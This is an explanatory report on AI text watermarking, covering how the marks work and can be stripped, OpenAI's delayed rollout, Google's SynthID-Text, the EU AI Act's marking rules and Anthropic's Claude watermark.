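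That trick works because the detector calculates its score from runs of tokens. In April 2023 Aaronson told AXRP that his scheme used runs of five. When ChatGPT writes with special characters between the words, it picks each word based on runs that include those characters. Deleting them changes the runs, so the detector computes numbers unrelated to the ones ChatGPT used.

Ordinary edits do the same damage more gradually, since each changed token spoils every five-token run that contains it. If a student replaces 5% of the tokens at random, about 77% of the runs survive (0.95⁵). If the student replaces 25%, about 24% survive, and translation leaves almost none.

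Whether this is a good reason to wait depends on whom the watermark is supposed to catch. A propaganda operation will strip it. Ian, a Daily Nous commenter who had taught for 15 years, thought most students probably wouldn't bother. Ian compared watermarks to speed limits, which reduce dangerous driving even though determined speeders can often get away with it. In January of that year, Brookings had likewise argued that a realistic aim is to make watermarks harder to evade, so that detectors can identify most AI text even if they are of little use in high-stakes cases. Nate Sharadin, another commenter, objected that any capable model can paraphrase the text, and that a company can only show that a text came from its own model. Ian has the better argument about lazy students, as long as all the popular chatbots have watermarks. If a free and equally good one has none, students can easily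 avoid the mark by using that one.

OpenAI was also less strict about removal elsewhere. In early 2024 it began attaching C2PA metadata to images from DALL·E 3, although it noted in a case study that March that a screenshot removes such metadata. In the August update it named metadata as a promising alternative for text, because a cryptographic signature produces no false positives. But ordinary file metadata is lost when someone copies and pastes the text. If easy removal had been the main objection, OpenAI should have liked metadata less than the watermark. Its preference makes more sense if it worried more about falsely accusing people than about failing to detect AI text.

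### People writing in a second language

OpenAI wrote, without giving figures, that its research suggested the watermark could affect some groups more than others. It gave the example of non-native English speakers, who might face a stigma for getting writing help from AI.

Gizmodo mistakenly took this to mean that the tool might be biased against such writers, as detectors that rely on writing style had been. A watermark's false positive rate doesn't depend on who wrote the text.

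The harm OpenAI described occurs when the detector correctly identifies watermarked text. If a student writes an essay in clumsy English and asks ChatGPT to correct it, the corrected version may carry the watermark, and so may an essay that ChatGPT wrote from scratch. A teacher can't use the detector to distinguish between the two. People who need more help with their English will end up with more watermarked text.

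Schools could deal with much of this by allowing language help and asking students to declare it, but they cannot stop other readers from thinking less of marked text. A Daily Nous commenter called Simon gave the example of a government report that is at least as good as any other but that people would reject if they knew AI had helped write it. Others replied that if people would reject the report for that, it is a reason to tell them. Better detection rates would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what readers are entitled to know.

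### Who should hold the detector

Teachers need a detector to check for a watermark. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's staff discussed giving the detector to educators, or to companies that help schools find plagiarism and AI-written work. The risk was that if too many people had access, someone could work out the watermark's pattern.

Anyone who managed that could also forge the watermark. To deal with forgery, Aaronson suggested on AXRP that ChatGPT could offer a permanent link to an official copy of a conversation. People could then use the link to prove that ChatGPT had written something outrageous.

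OpenAI faced the same choice with a classifier that recognizes DALL·E 3 images. In March 2024 it said the question of access was still open, and in May it invited research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits to apply. It could have started the same way with text, but a few labs are much easier to supervise than thousands of schools, and letting a plagiarism company check essays for all those schools would come close to general access. Some advocates want anyone to be able to check a text. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *This is fine*, treats such a service as a normal part of a watermark. Researchers have since proposed designs that would make wider access safer.

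### What outsiders could have tested in 2024

Outsiders could have tested how easily text watermarks can be removed without OpenAI's help. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published their green-list method in 2023, so anyone could watermark the output of an open model, translate it to French and back, and run the detector again. The results would have shown how such watermarks behave in general, but not how well OpenAI's version held up.

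Outside researchers would have needed access to OpenAI's detector to measure its false positive rate, but OpenAI would not have had to turn the watermark on for customers. It could have let the researchers submit 10,000 essays written before 2022, none of which could contain the watermark. If the false positive rate was 1%, the detector should have flagged about 100 of them, give or take 20. The public would then have had a measured rate instead of the description "low". The researchers could also have compared the rates for writers with different first languages.

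Measuring the stigma that OpenAI feared would have required another kind of study, which also didn't need a watermark. Researchers could have given teachers identical essays, told some of the teachers that ChatGPT had corrected the English, and compared the grades.

The predicted loss of users, which by Aaronson's account mattered most to OpenAI's leadership, was much harder to check from outside. A pollster could have repeated OpenAI's survey and varied the question, for example by asking people to imagine that every chatbot had a watermark. But to see what customers would actually do, OpenAI would have had to announce the watermark in one country and compare usage there with usage elsewhere. Only OpenAI could run that experiment or see the figures.

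## Google's watermark in Gemini

Google began watermarking Gemini's text while OpenAI was still debating its own watermark. On May 14, 2024, Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, announced in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* that text from the Gemini app and website would carry a hidden mark. That October, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described the method, which they call SynthID-Text, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in the journal Nature. They believe it was the first text watermark that any company had deployed at scale.

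### A knockout tournament for the next word

Like the Gumbel method, SynthID-Text leaves the model alone and changes only how the software draws the next token from the model's probabilities. For each token, the software does the following:

1. It combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a seed.
2. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament. Each score is like a separate coin toss.
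3. It draws candidates at random according to the model's probabilities. The same token can come up several times. Two rounds need four candidates, three rounds need eight.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round goes through, and chance decides ties.
5. It repeats this with the winners and the next round's scores until one token is left. The model writes that token.

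Take Bray's fruit again, and suppose the key produces these scores:

| Word | Model's probability | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mango | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| lychee | 33% | 0 | 1 |
| papaya | 17% | 1 | 1 |

The software draws four candidates and gets mango, lychee, papaya and mango. In the first match, mango beats lychee by 1 to 0. In the second, papaya and mango tie at 1, so the software picks papaya at random. Papaya then beats mango in the final by 1 to 0, so the model writes "papaya", its least likely option.

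Another draw could have produced a different word. A word with probability p before a round has probability p × (1 + g − s) after it, where g is the word's score in that round and s is the combined probability of all words that score 1. In round 1, s is 2/3, so mango rises to 67% and papaya to 22%, while lychee falls to 11%. After round 2, mango is at 44%, papaya at 37% and lychee at 19%. All three words remain possible, unlike with the plain Gumbel method.

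Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. Actually running them would require more than a billion candidates per token, but software can calculate the probabilities round by round instead, as described above.

### The unbiased version and the stronger one

The two-candidate match is unbiased, or "non-distortionary" in the paper's terms. Across all possible keys, g and s both average ½, so by the formula the word's average probability after a round is p × (1 + ½ − ½) = p. The same holds for every later round.

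Using three or more candidates in each match strengthens the watermark but changes the model's average word probabilities. Suppose the model gives one word a 90% probability and another 10%. In a single round with three candidates per match, the unlikely word wins 11.8% of the time on average, because it has more chances to enter a match and outscore the likely word. Dathathri and colleagues offer this biased version for cases where detection matters more than quality. In their tests, it detected more watermarked texts than the green-list method did for the same loss of quality.

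Google chose the unbiased version for Gemini. It applies the usual fix for repeated phrases only within each answer, so several answers to the same prompt are still somewhat more alike than they would be without a watermark. Google accepted this because preventing it would make the watermark harder to detect and require more computation.

### How the detector averages the scores

The detector uses the key to recompute each token's score in every round, then averages the scores across all tokens and rounds.

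A 200-token text with 30 rounds has 6,000 scores. In unmarked text, each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average should be close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√6,000 ≈ 0.0065. A threshold of 0.515 would therefore wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts.

Marked text averages higher because winners tend to have 1s. Two candidates drawn from the fruit probabilities are different words 61% of the time. When they differ, the winner has a 1 in three cases out of four, because a word with a 1 beats a word with a 0. When both are the same word, the winner has a 1 only half the time. Overall, the winner of a first-round match has a 1 in about 65% of cases. After "The ball rolls down the", where "hill" has a 99% probability, the figure is 50.5%, barely different from human writing.

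Later rounds add less evidence because earlier ones have already narrowed the choice. With the scores in the table, the chance that two candidates differ falls from 61% in the first round to 49% in the second. Dathathri and colleagues therefore also describe a weighted average. For their main results, they used a detector trained on marked and unmarked text to weigh each piece of evidence.

### Detection and text length

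Dathathri and colleagues measured detection on three small open models, two from Google's Gemma family and one from the French company Mistral. They prompted the models with questions that take several sentences of explanation to answer, and used human answers to such questions as the unmarked texts. They set the threshold to flag 1% of the human answers.

Watermarks were easier to detect in longer texts, and at the same length SynthID-Text's watermark was detected more often than the Gumbel method's. The difference was largest when the model had little freedom in its choice of words, and the two methods performed about equally well when the model had more.

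Watermarks are much easier to detect in longer texts. Suppose a detector catches half of all marked 100-token texts at a false positive rate of 1%. If scores follow a bell curve and every token carries the same signal, it will catch 83% of marked texts at 200 tokens and 99% at 400, at the same false positive rate. These figures come from a rough calculation, not from Google's results, but detection should improve in roughly this way for any watermark whose detector adds up evidence token by token.

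The researchers also tried letting the detector decline to judge texts that fall close to the threshold. This kept the detection rate at 95% and the false positive rate at 1% among the texts it judged. A school might find such a tool more useful than one that classifies every text.

None of these detection results are for Gemini. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to choose the next word with less randomness, so the watermark could well be weaker in Gemini than in the small models they tested.

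### What 20 million Gemini answers showed

Google tested the watermark's effect on response quality in the live product. It sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

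This is strong evidence that the watermark doesn't make ordinary answers noticeably worse. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, which would barely affect an average. Users also rate only some answers, so the number of ratings was probably well below 20 million. And the ratings don't measure how people would feel if they knew the text was traceable, which OpenAI had asked its users about.

In a second, smaller test, raters compared side by side Gemma's watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions, judging grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. They showed no significant preference on any of the five. Only Google could repeat the Gemini experiment, but anyone can redo the analysis of this one because the researchers published the answers and ratings.

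### Which products carry the mark

Google's 2024 announcement covered the Gemini app and website but did not mention the API, which other companies use to build Gemini into their own products. This omission mattered little until the summer of 2026, when European law began to require marking and developers had to find out whether Google was already marking text for them.

A developer who runs a small game in the EU with scenes written by Gemini asked about watermarking on Google's developer forum, in the thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*. The developer had inspected a live API response and found no metadata about its origin. Someone replying on Google's behalf said that API text was not watermarked and that Google had no plans to change this. After "checking further with the team", the same person corrected the reply and said that the text was watermarked, including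 text from AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models, and from Antigravity, its coding tool.

Other developers asked when the watermark had been turned on, which models used it, and where Google had documented it. They were later told that Google doesn't publish activation dates for individual models, and were referred to a resource center for official documents.

| Where the text comes from | What Google has said about a text watermark |
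|---|---|
| Gemini app and website | Marked since May 2024 |
| Gemini API | First denied, then confirmed in August 2026 |
| AI Studio and Antigravity | Confirmed in August 2026 |
| Vertex AI, the Google Cloud version | Developers asked; no direct answer |
| Open models that people run themselves | Marked only if the operator adds it |

The correction is probably right, since the person had consulted colleagues before reversing a clear statement. But a forum post is weak support for a legal compliance file, and the later reply included a warning that forum answers are not legal advice. Somebody answering for Google also got a basic fact about the watermark wrong, and the developers could not catch the error by testing the text.

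### Who can check Gemini text

Google has never given the general public a detector for Gemini text, and its plans for a narrower group have changed. In May 2025 it launched the SynthID Detector, a website for checking whether Google's AI made something. In *SynthID Detector*, Pushmeet Kohli (2025) invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list. He described uploading "an image, audio track, video or piece of text", but added in a footnote that text and video detection would follow "in the coming weeks".

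By November 2025, Google DeepMind was inviting people to upload a "text snippet" on its product page, *SynthID*. But in April 2026 the sign-up form for the portal, *SynthID Detector onboarding form*, listed only images, audio and video. The form also restricted access to active journalists and verification professionals with a work email address, which left out most academic researchers.

In early October 2026, Google opened the portal to anyone who signs in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). It recognizes SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 20 file formats it accepts, none of which is for text. The terms also ban bulk checks by software. If Google added text under the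 same terms, outsiders still could not run the hundreds of thousands of checks needed to measure a very low false positive rate.

Outsiders can't use Google's other tools to check text for the watermark either. The Gemini app's check takes an image, a video or an audio file, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. Google Cloud has a detection service in private preview, but only for images. According to the forum reply, text support is in development, with no date given. The Cloud service may not even test for the watermark, because Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images* describes a tool that looks for telltale flaws in the pixels, more like a style detector than a key-based one.

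According to the same forum reply, from late 2026, no public or self-service tool exists for verifying the watermark in text from the Gemini API. Google can check, and so can anyone it privately gives access to.

### Why the published code does not help

Google published the method. On the day the Nature paper appeared, it released SynthID-Text as free software through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Hugging Face, *Introducing SynthID Text*, 2024). Anyone can download it, watermark the output of an open model, and run the detector on the result.

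Outsiders can't use the detector to find the watermark in Gemini's text without Google's key, because the scores depend on that key. Suppose a researcher makes up a key and runs the detector on a Gemini answer of 200 tokens. The made-up key produces 6,000 scores unrelated to the ones Google used when the model wrote the text. These scores average about 0.5 whether or not the text is watermarked, so the researcher learns nothing from them.

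The detector must also match Gemini's settings. It must split the text into the same tokens, look back over the same number of tokens for each seed, and use the same rounds. The paper gives four tokens and 30 rounds for its experiments, but Google may have chosen other values for Gemini. The released code also doesn't show how well Google protects its production system. Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text*, the manual for the research version, warns that this version is not for production use and that the function behind its scores is not guaranteed to be cryptographically secure.

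Because Google has published its watermarking method, outsiders can check the proof that it is unbiased, measure how well it can be detected in texts of different lengths, and test how much paraphrasing it survives. For Gemini itself, they can run only black-box tests, which use just the model's outputs.

### Why Google could go first

Google has explained how it made a watermark practical for a product with millions of users. Kohli told Axios that a watermark must preserve quality, work accurately, and run at large scale without much extra computation (*Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). Watermarking with 30 rounds added 0.57% to the time per token on one of the Gemma models. The researchers also made the method work with speculative sampling, a common way to speed up chatbots in which a small model proposes the next few tokens and the large one accepts or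 rejects them.

Google probably released its watermark when OpenAI didn't because the two companies judged the commercial risk differently. Engineering doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI's watermark had apparently been ready since August 2023, and in Google's own test the Gumbel method slowed the model by only 0.26%. Google has not published its reasoning about the commercial risk, so the explanations below are inferences.

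Restricted detection seems to be the most important factor. In OpenAI's survey, most users had worried about false accusations. A student who used Gemini in 2024 had much less to fear, because no teacher could run the detector. Google could therefore watermark text while avoiding most of the consequences that might drive users away. This explanation fits later events only partly, because Google planned to give selected testers a text detector in 2025, so it can't have been determined to keep one from everybody. Google may also have withheld the detector for security, since people can use one to practice removing or forging the watermark. However, it accepted that risk for images, audio and video, and still left text out.

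Low publicity may have helped too. Google introduced the text watermark in a technical blog post that also covered video, and readers can't see the mark. Most Gemini users have probably never heard of it. But Google also published the method in Nature and discussed it with reporters, so this explanation works only if few ordinary users follow such news.

Google's project also had more internal backing than OpenAI's prototype, which came from a visiting scientist and one colleague. Google had been watermarking AI images under the SynthID name since 2023, so text was an addition to an existing program. The Nature paper has 24 authors, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

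Finally, a watermark can be useful to its owner even if nobody else can detect it. The Nature paper cites research showing that models deteriorate when developers train them on AI-generated text. Google could use a private detector to filter Gemini's writing out of the web pages it collects for training. The paper doesn't describe Google doing this, and security would explain the secrecy at least as well.

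A public text detector would test the first of these explanations. Google signed the EU's Code of Practice in July 2026, although Massin (2026) voiced the company's concern about added regulatory complexity in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. According to PPC Land, the Code's requirement for interoperable detection takes effect on February 2, 2027. If that requirement leads Google to let teachers check whether text came from Gemini, Gemini's usage figures will show whether students mind.

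## The EU rule that made text marking compulsory

Since August 2, 2026, companies that launch a chatbot in the European Union have had to mark the text it generates. The duty comes from Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Unlike the White House pledges of 2023, it covers text and carries fines.

### Who must mark text, and from when

Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text. A provider is, roughly, the company that offers the system under its own name. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reprints the article's wording, which requires providers to mark the output "in a machine-readable format" and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated".

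Article 2 of the Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). An American or Chinese company with European customers therefore has the same duty as a French one.

The law firm Paul Weiss lists the exceptions: systems that only assist with standard editing, systems that do not substantially alter the user's input, and systems for detecting, preventing or prosecuting crimes. A spelling checker fits the editing exception. A general chatbot is harder to classify, because it corrects commas for one user and writes a whole essay for the next. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, points out that the exception still allows a company to mark edited text, so a company can mark everything instead of sorting requests. If the chatbot only fixes commas,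 the result carries little of the watermark anyway, because the model mostly copies the user's words.

The duty was originally due to apply to every system on August 2, 2026, two years after the AI Act entered into force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 111(4) to the Act, which gave providers of systems already on the market before August 2 until December 2, 2026 to comply. Newer systems still had to comply from August 2. The question-and-answer page for the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives the same two dates. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

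### What the marks have to achieve

Article 50(2) requires providers' technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is ...". Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The article sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the article, defines the four requirements more closely:

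- Effective: people can get the detection result and understand what it means. The Code attaches no number to this.
- Reliable: the detector distinguishes the company's output from other content with low error rates, across different lengths and kinds of text.
- Robust: the mark survives ordinary changes and plausible attacks. For text, the Code's examples include swapped words, inserted characters, look-alike letters from other alphabets, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back.
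- Interoperable: people can detect marked content whichever company's technique marked it.

A strict reading of the robustness requirement would rule out the watermarks described so far, because translating the text removes most of the signal. The feasibility clause makes compliance possible. After a developer released a tool for removing the watermark from Claude's text, Edwards concluded that the tool did not realistically put Anthropic in breach, because the law requires state-of-the-art precautions, not a mark that nobody can remove. The developer did not break the AI Act either, because its marking duty applies only to providers.

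The same clause makes a breach harder to prove. If a regulator finds that a detector misses half of all marked texts, the company can reply that nothing better was feasible at a reasonable cost. The company would find it much harder to argue that no text watermark was feasible at all, because Google had been running one since 2024 and had published the method and code. Google's voluntary decision therefore probably raised the standard for everyone else.

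### Who enforces the rule

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). For a large company, the higher figure applies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The omnibus put the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in sole charge of supervising most products whose maker also developed the underlying model. These should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other products, such as a start-up's writing assistant that runs on another company's model.

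The AI Office can demand information, inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain it, and can appoint independent experts and auditors to help. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose a penalty for every day of delay.

With these powers, the AI Office could obtain evidence that no outside researcher has. Its auditors could compare a model's answers with the watermark on and off. If they examined the keys to test the detector, they would also see whether each customer had a separate key, although Article 50(2) does not forbid separate keys.

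The AI Office can act on a complaint, and if a national authority asks it to look into a company, it has four months to say whether it will. Under the European Union's omnibus, the office must publish any decision that finds a company in breach or makes a company's promises binding, including the company's name and any penalty. But a company's ordinary correspondence with the office can stay confidential, so a lack of published decisions would not show that every company complies.

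### What the Code requires for text

Six independent experts led the drafting of the Code, which the Commission published on June 10, 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that companies could use it to show that they comply. A company that signs must accept every commitment in the section for providers.

Companies that don't sign the Code have to show compliance in another way. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), they may have to compare their own measures with the Code's and may get more requests for information. The Code states that even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

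Signatories must mark most content, including text in files such as PDFs and Word documents, with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's on-screen reply, needs only the watermark because it can't carry metadata. Companies may also log their output, but a log alone is not enough.

Texts under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, are exempt. The drafters chose this threshold because current methods can mark text of that length with "at least a basic level of reliability", and they expect the threshold to fall. The exemption makes technical sense, but it covers most social media posts. Someone could use a chatbot to write thousands of short political comments without the company having to mark any of them.

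### Who gets the detector

Signatories of the Code must provide a free detector, which must normally be open to the general public if the public may encounter the content. Because watermarks in free-form text are less reliable, the Code lets a company restrict its detector for such text to verified experts with a legitimate need. These include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and universities, and civil society groups. The restriction is supposed to end once better detectors become the state of the art.

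The Code defines a marking system as "effective" if ordinary people can get and understand the results, but for text it lets the company deny most people access to the detector. Its drafters apparently considered a misleading result worse than no result.

However, the Code requires signatories to give verified researchers free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests", which is more than any company had offered voluntarily. This access should allow the hundreds of thousands of checks needed to confirm a very low false positive rate. A company might still try to impose a limit, since the Code also encourages rate limits as a defense against attacks.

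Signatories must also publish information on how to get access. Google, which still has no public detector for Gemini's text, could comply by giving verified experts private access. If Google doesn't explain how to apply, or refuses a qualified researcher, the researcher will have a specific complaint to take to the AI Office.

A teacher with a suspicious essay also doesn't know which company's detector to use. Trying them all raises the risk of a false accusation. With ten independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, a human-written essay has almost a 10% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰). By February 2, 2027, signatories must adopt a way of connecting their detectors. They can choose a common method for sending queries, a shared detector, or a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use. The signpost would avoid most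 of the unnecessary checks, but making it publicly readable may also make it easier to remove from text.

### Tests, records and evidence

Signatories must test how often their detector makes mistakes, both before launch and regularly afterward. They must test it on their own marked text and on other content, in various lengths and styles, and repeat the tests after edits and attacks. Until recognized benchmarks exist, they may use internal ones. Hiring outside experts is optional, and the Code does not require companies to publish the results.

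They must also keep an up-to-date description of how they comply. A regulator that makes a reasoned request can see this document and use the marking and detection tools, but must protect trade secrets.

| Duty | Evidence it produces | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark text of 200 tokens or more | The marked text | Anyone with access to the detector |
| Provide a detector | Detection results, with a signed copy on request | Verified experts, or everyone if the company allows it |
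| Explain how to get access | Published instructions | Everyone |
| Test for errors and resistance to editing | Test results | Regulators, and the public if the company publishes them |
| Document compliance | A written description | Regulators, on request |

The detector is the most valuable of these for outsiders. With it, a researcher can check whether a company applies the watermark, which products it covers, how often the detector finds it and how often it flags unmarked text. The researcher could not confirm that the watermark leaves the model's answers as good as before, or that it doesn't identify users. Because the Code sets no minimum rates, a poor result would not by itself prove a breach, but the public could use the results to compare companies.

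### Where the other companies stand

By November 18, 2026, 103 organizations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's list (2026). The table shows where five other large developers stand. Its last column comes from the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey, which did not include Microsoft or the French AI company Mistral.

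| Company | Signed the providers' section | Text watermark in the July 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Not found |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not covered |
| Mistral | Yes | Not covered |
| xAI | No | Not found |
| DeepSeek | No | Not found |

The survey predates the marking duty by more than a year, so it can't show whether any of these companies had a text watermark by December 2026. Signing the Code doesn't show that either, since OpenAI had agreed to it by August 2026, about two months before announcing a text watermark.

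The Commission's list of signatories includes neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, under either section of the Code. xAI had earlier signed only the safety and security chapter of a separate EU code for general-purpose AI models, according to the Commission. Meta signed this Code but is missing from the list for the other one.

xAI and DeepSeek can legally stay out of the Code, and they may comply with Article 50(2) in their own way. But they have not made the Code's commitment to give researchers a detector, so outsiders would have more trouble checking whether they comply.

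### Why open-weight models are a hard case

Mistral and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. The watermarking methods described earlier work in the software that draws the next token from the model's probabilities, and whoever runs the model controls that software. The developer can supply a version with a watermark, but the user can switch the watermark off or use ordinary random sampling instead.

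The key is also a problem. If the developer puts one key in the published software, anyone can read it and use it to remove or forge the watermark. If each operator creates a private key instead, each key needs its own detector, and a teacher would have to know who ran the model to choose the right one.

The law places the duty on the company that turns the model into a product. According to the Commission's signing page, Article 50(2) does not directly bind companies that provide only models. If a Spanish start-up builds a chatbot on a downloaded model, it has to mark the chatbot's text. DeepSeek has to mark the text of a chatbot it offers to Europeans itself, but not the text produced by every copy of its weights.

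The Code encourages model developers to build in a watermark that product makers can use. It can do little about a propagandist who runs the model on a private computer and leaves the watermark off. A regulator would first have to find that person, with no mark in the text to help. Developers could try to train the watermark into the model's weights, but a skilled user could weaken it by retraining the model.

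### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942) also took effect on August 2, 2026. Its definition of generative AI mentions text, but its duties to mark content and offer a free detection tool cover only images, video and audio. Edwards calls the act very similar to the EU rule, but appears to be mistaken in writing that large platforms will have to watermark AI-generated text from 2027.

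China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 1, 2025, cover text. They require visible notices in certain services, including chatbots, and a hidden label in the metadata of generated files. They encourage digital watermarks but don't require them, so DeepSeek can comply in China without a statistical text watermark. Outsiders can check for a visible notice by looking at the screen, but a user who copies only the text leaves both the notice and the file metadata behind.

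### Did the law cause the rollouts?

The timing at Anthropic and OpenAI strongly suggests that the EU rule prompted them to act. In July 2026 Anthropic cited legal deadlines to explain its preparations. In *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem*, OpenAI (2026) welcomed the Code on June 11 and listed its existing marks, all for images. By August it was telling ChatGPT users that it planned to extend them to text, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. In October it began marking text for users in the EU, where the law required it. OpenAI had had a working text watermark since about 2023, so a technical breakthrough doesn't explain why it waited until 2026.

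The law also addressed a commercial worry that had apparently held OpenAI back, that users might switch to a rival without a watermark. Article 50(2) applies to the rivals too, although people can still turn to open-weight models or to a company that ignores the rule. Information Age reported that some people did cancel their Claude subscriptions over the watermark, but it gave no numbers.

Google is the main counterexample. It began marking Gemini's text in May 2024, a month before the EU signed the AI Act into law and more than two years before the marking requirement applied. Google may have expected the rule, but it could have waited, as its competitors did.

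The law also doesn't fully explain why Anthropic marks text worldwide. *Provenance, Not Proof*, an analysis from the United Nations University, describes this as a choice that the EU rule did not require and suggests that a single version was simpler and cheaper to maintain. That is plausible, but OpenAI's decision to start in the EU shows that a company can run a regional version.

The White House pledge covered images but not text, so this doesn't prove that voluntary pledges fail. OpenAI began adding metadata to images in early 2024, well before any EU deadline. The fairest conclusion is that Google showed text marking was practical, and the law made Anthropic and OpenAI do it when they did.

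All the companies in this report that are known to have a text watermark also signed the Code, so they were willing to cooperate. xAI and DeepSeek will be a harder test of the rule, because the AI Office will have to find out whether they mark text for European users and act if they don't. The last grace period ended only on December 2.

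## Anthropic's watermark on Claude

Anthropic disclosed its text watermark in August 2026 by updating a help page. It had never announced one before, and *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, 2024) had found no strong evidence of one in Claude 3. In early December, most people still had no way to check a text for the watermark.

### From help page to private preview

The notice was online by August 11, when Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) described its terms. Models launched on or after August 2 would watermark their text worldwide, and older models would follow during the EU's transition period. Customers cannot turn the watermark off. Anthropic published the notice on a help page instead of making a product announcement, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg took as a sign that the company saw the watermark as compliance,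 not a feature.

After several days of complaints, Anthropic published a longer explanation on August 14. It began, "Future Claude models will generate text that contains a watermark", which suggests that existing models didn't do so yet. But *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of Business Insider's reporting, said watermarking started on August 2. Outsiders couldn't use the detector to check, because Anthropic had not opened it to anyone. By mid-September, two new models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, were watermarking their text, according to *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026).

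Anthropic opened its detector to fewer people than it had reportedly planned. In mid-August, 凤凰网科技 reported that the company planned a free API that would let users and third parties check for the mark. The API opened around the start of September to regulators, media outlets and researchers, according to Renascence's *Anthropic opens Claude AI text detection to regulators, media, fact-checkers, and others* (2026). In December it was still in private preview. Anthropic says it will widen access over time but has set no date, so it has delayed the original plan but not clearly broken a promise.

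### Which models carry the mark

Anthropic added the oldest models last. On November 13, it listed 14 models with text watermarks. By December 3, the day after the transition period ended, it listed 19.

| Claude models | Text mark listed on November 13 | Text mark listed on December 3 | On AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry | May lack the mark under changed sampling settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
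| Fable 5, 5.1, 5.2; Mythos 5, 5.1, 5.2; Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.5; Sonnet 5, 5.5; Haiku 5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No warning |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.5, 4.6; Sonnet 4.5; Haiku 4.5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The watermark covers Anthropic's chat apps, its API and its coding tool, Claude Code. It also covers Claude models that customers use through the three cloud companies in the table. Three models got it later on Amazon's service, where Anthropic expected to finish adding it by November 10.

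The warning in the last column concerns temperature, top_k and top_p, which developers can change. Top_k limits the choice of next token to a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top_p limits it to the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen probability.

All three can reduce entropy. In Bray's fruit example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises mango's probability from 50% to 88%, which cuts the entropy from 1.01 to 0.38. By Aaronson's rule, a detector would then need about seven times as much text. Setting top_k to 1 leaves only one token to choose from, so the text can't carry a watermark.

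This would affect any model, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic warns about only six. Anthropic gives no reason on the help page.

### Why users outside Europe get it too

A software engineer asked Anthropic on X why text should be marked for a paying customer who wasn't an EU citizen. Anthropic answered in its August 14 explanation that "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". It added that it would keep evaluating other approaches, so worldwide marking may not be permanent.

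A regional limit is awkward. If an American firm builds a chatbot on Claude and sells it in Spain, Anthropic may see only requests from the American firm.

Some people go further and argue that the law requires Anthropic to mark everything Claude writes, because Anthropic can't know where a text will end up. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, replies that a manufacturer can sell a drug in the United States even though somebody might export it to Europe, where it isn't approved. He thinks the exporter should be liable instead. OpenAI evidently didn't read the law as requiring worldwide marking either, since it started with EU users. Anthropic's own explanation is more modest and more believable. It says it had no good way to separate European text from the rest by the deadline.

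### Processed by Claude, not necessarily written by Claude

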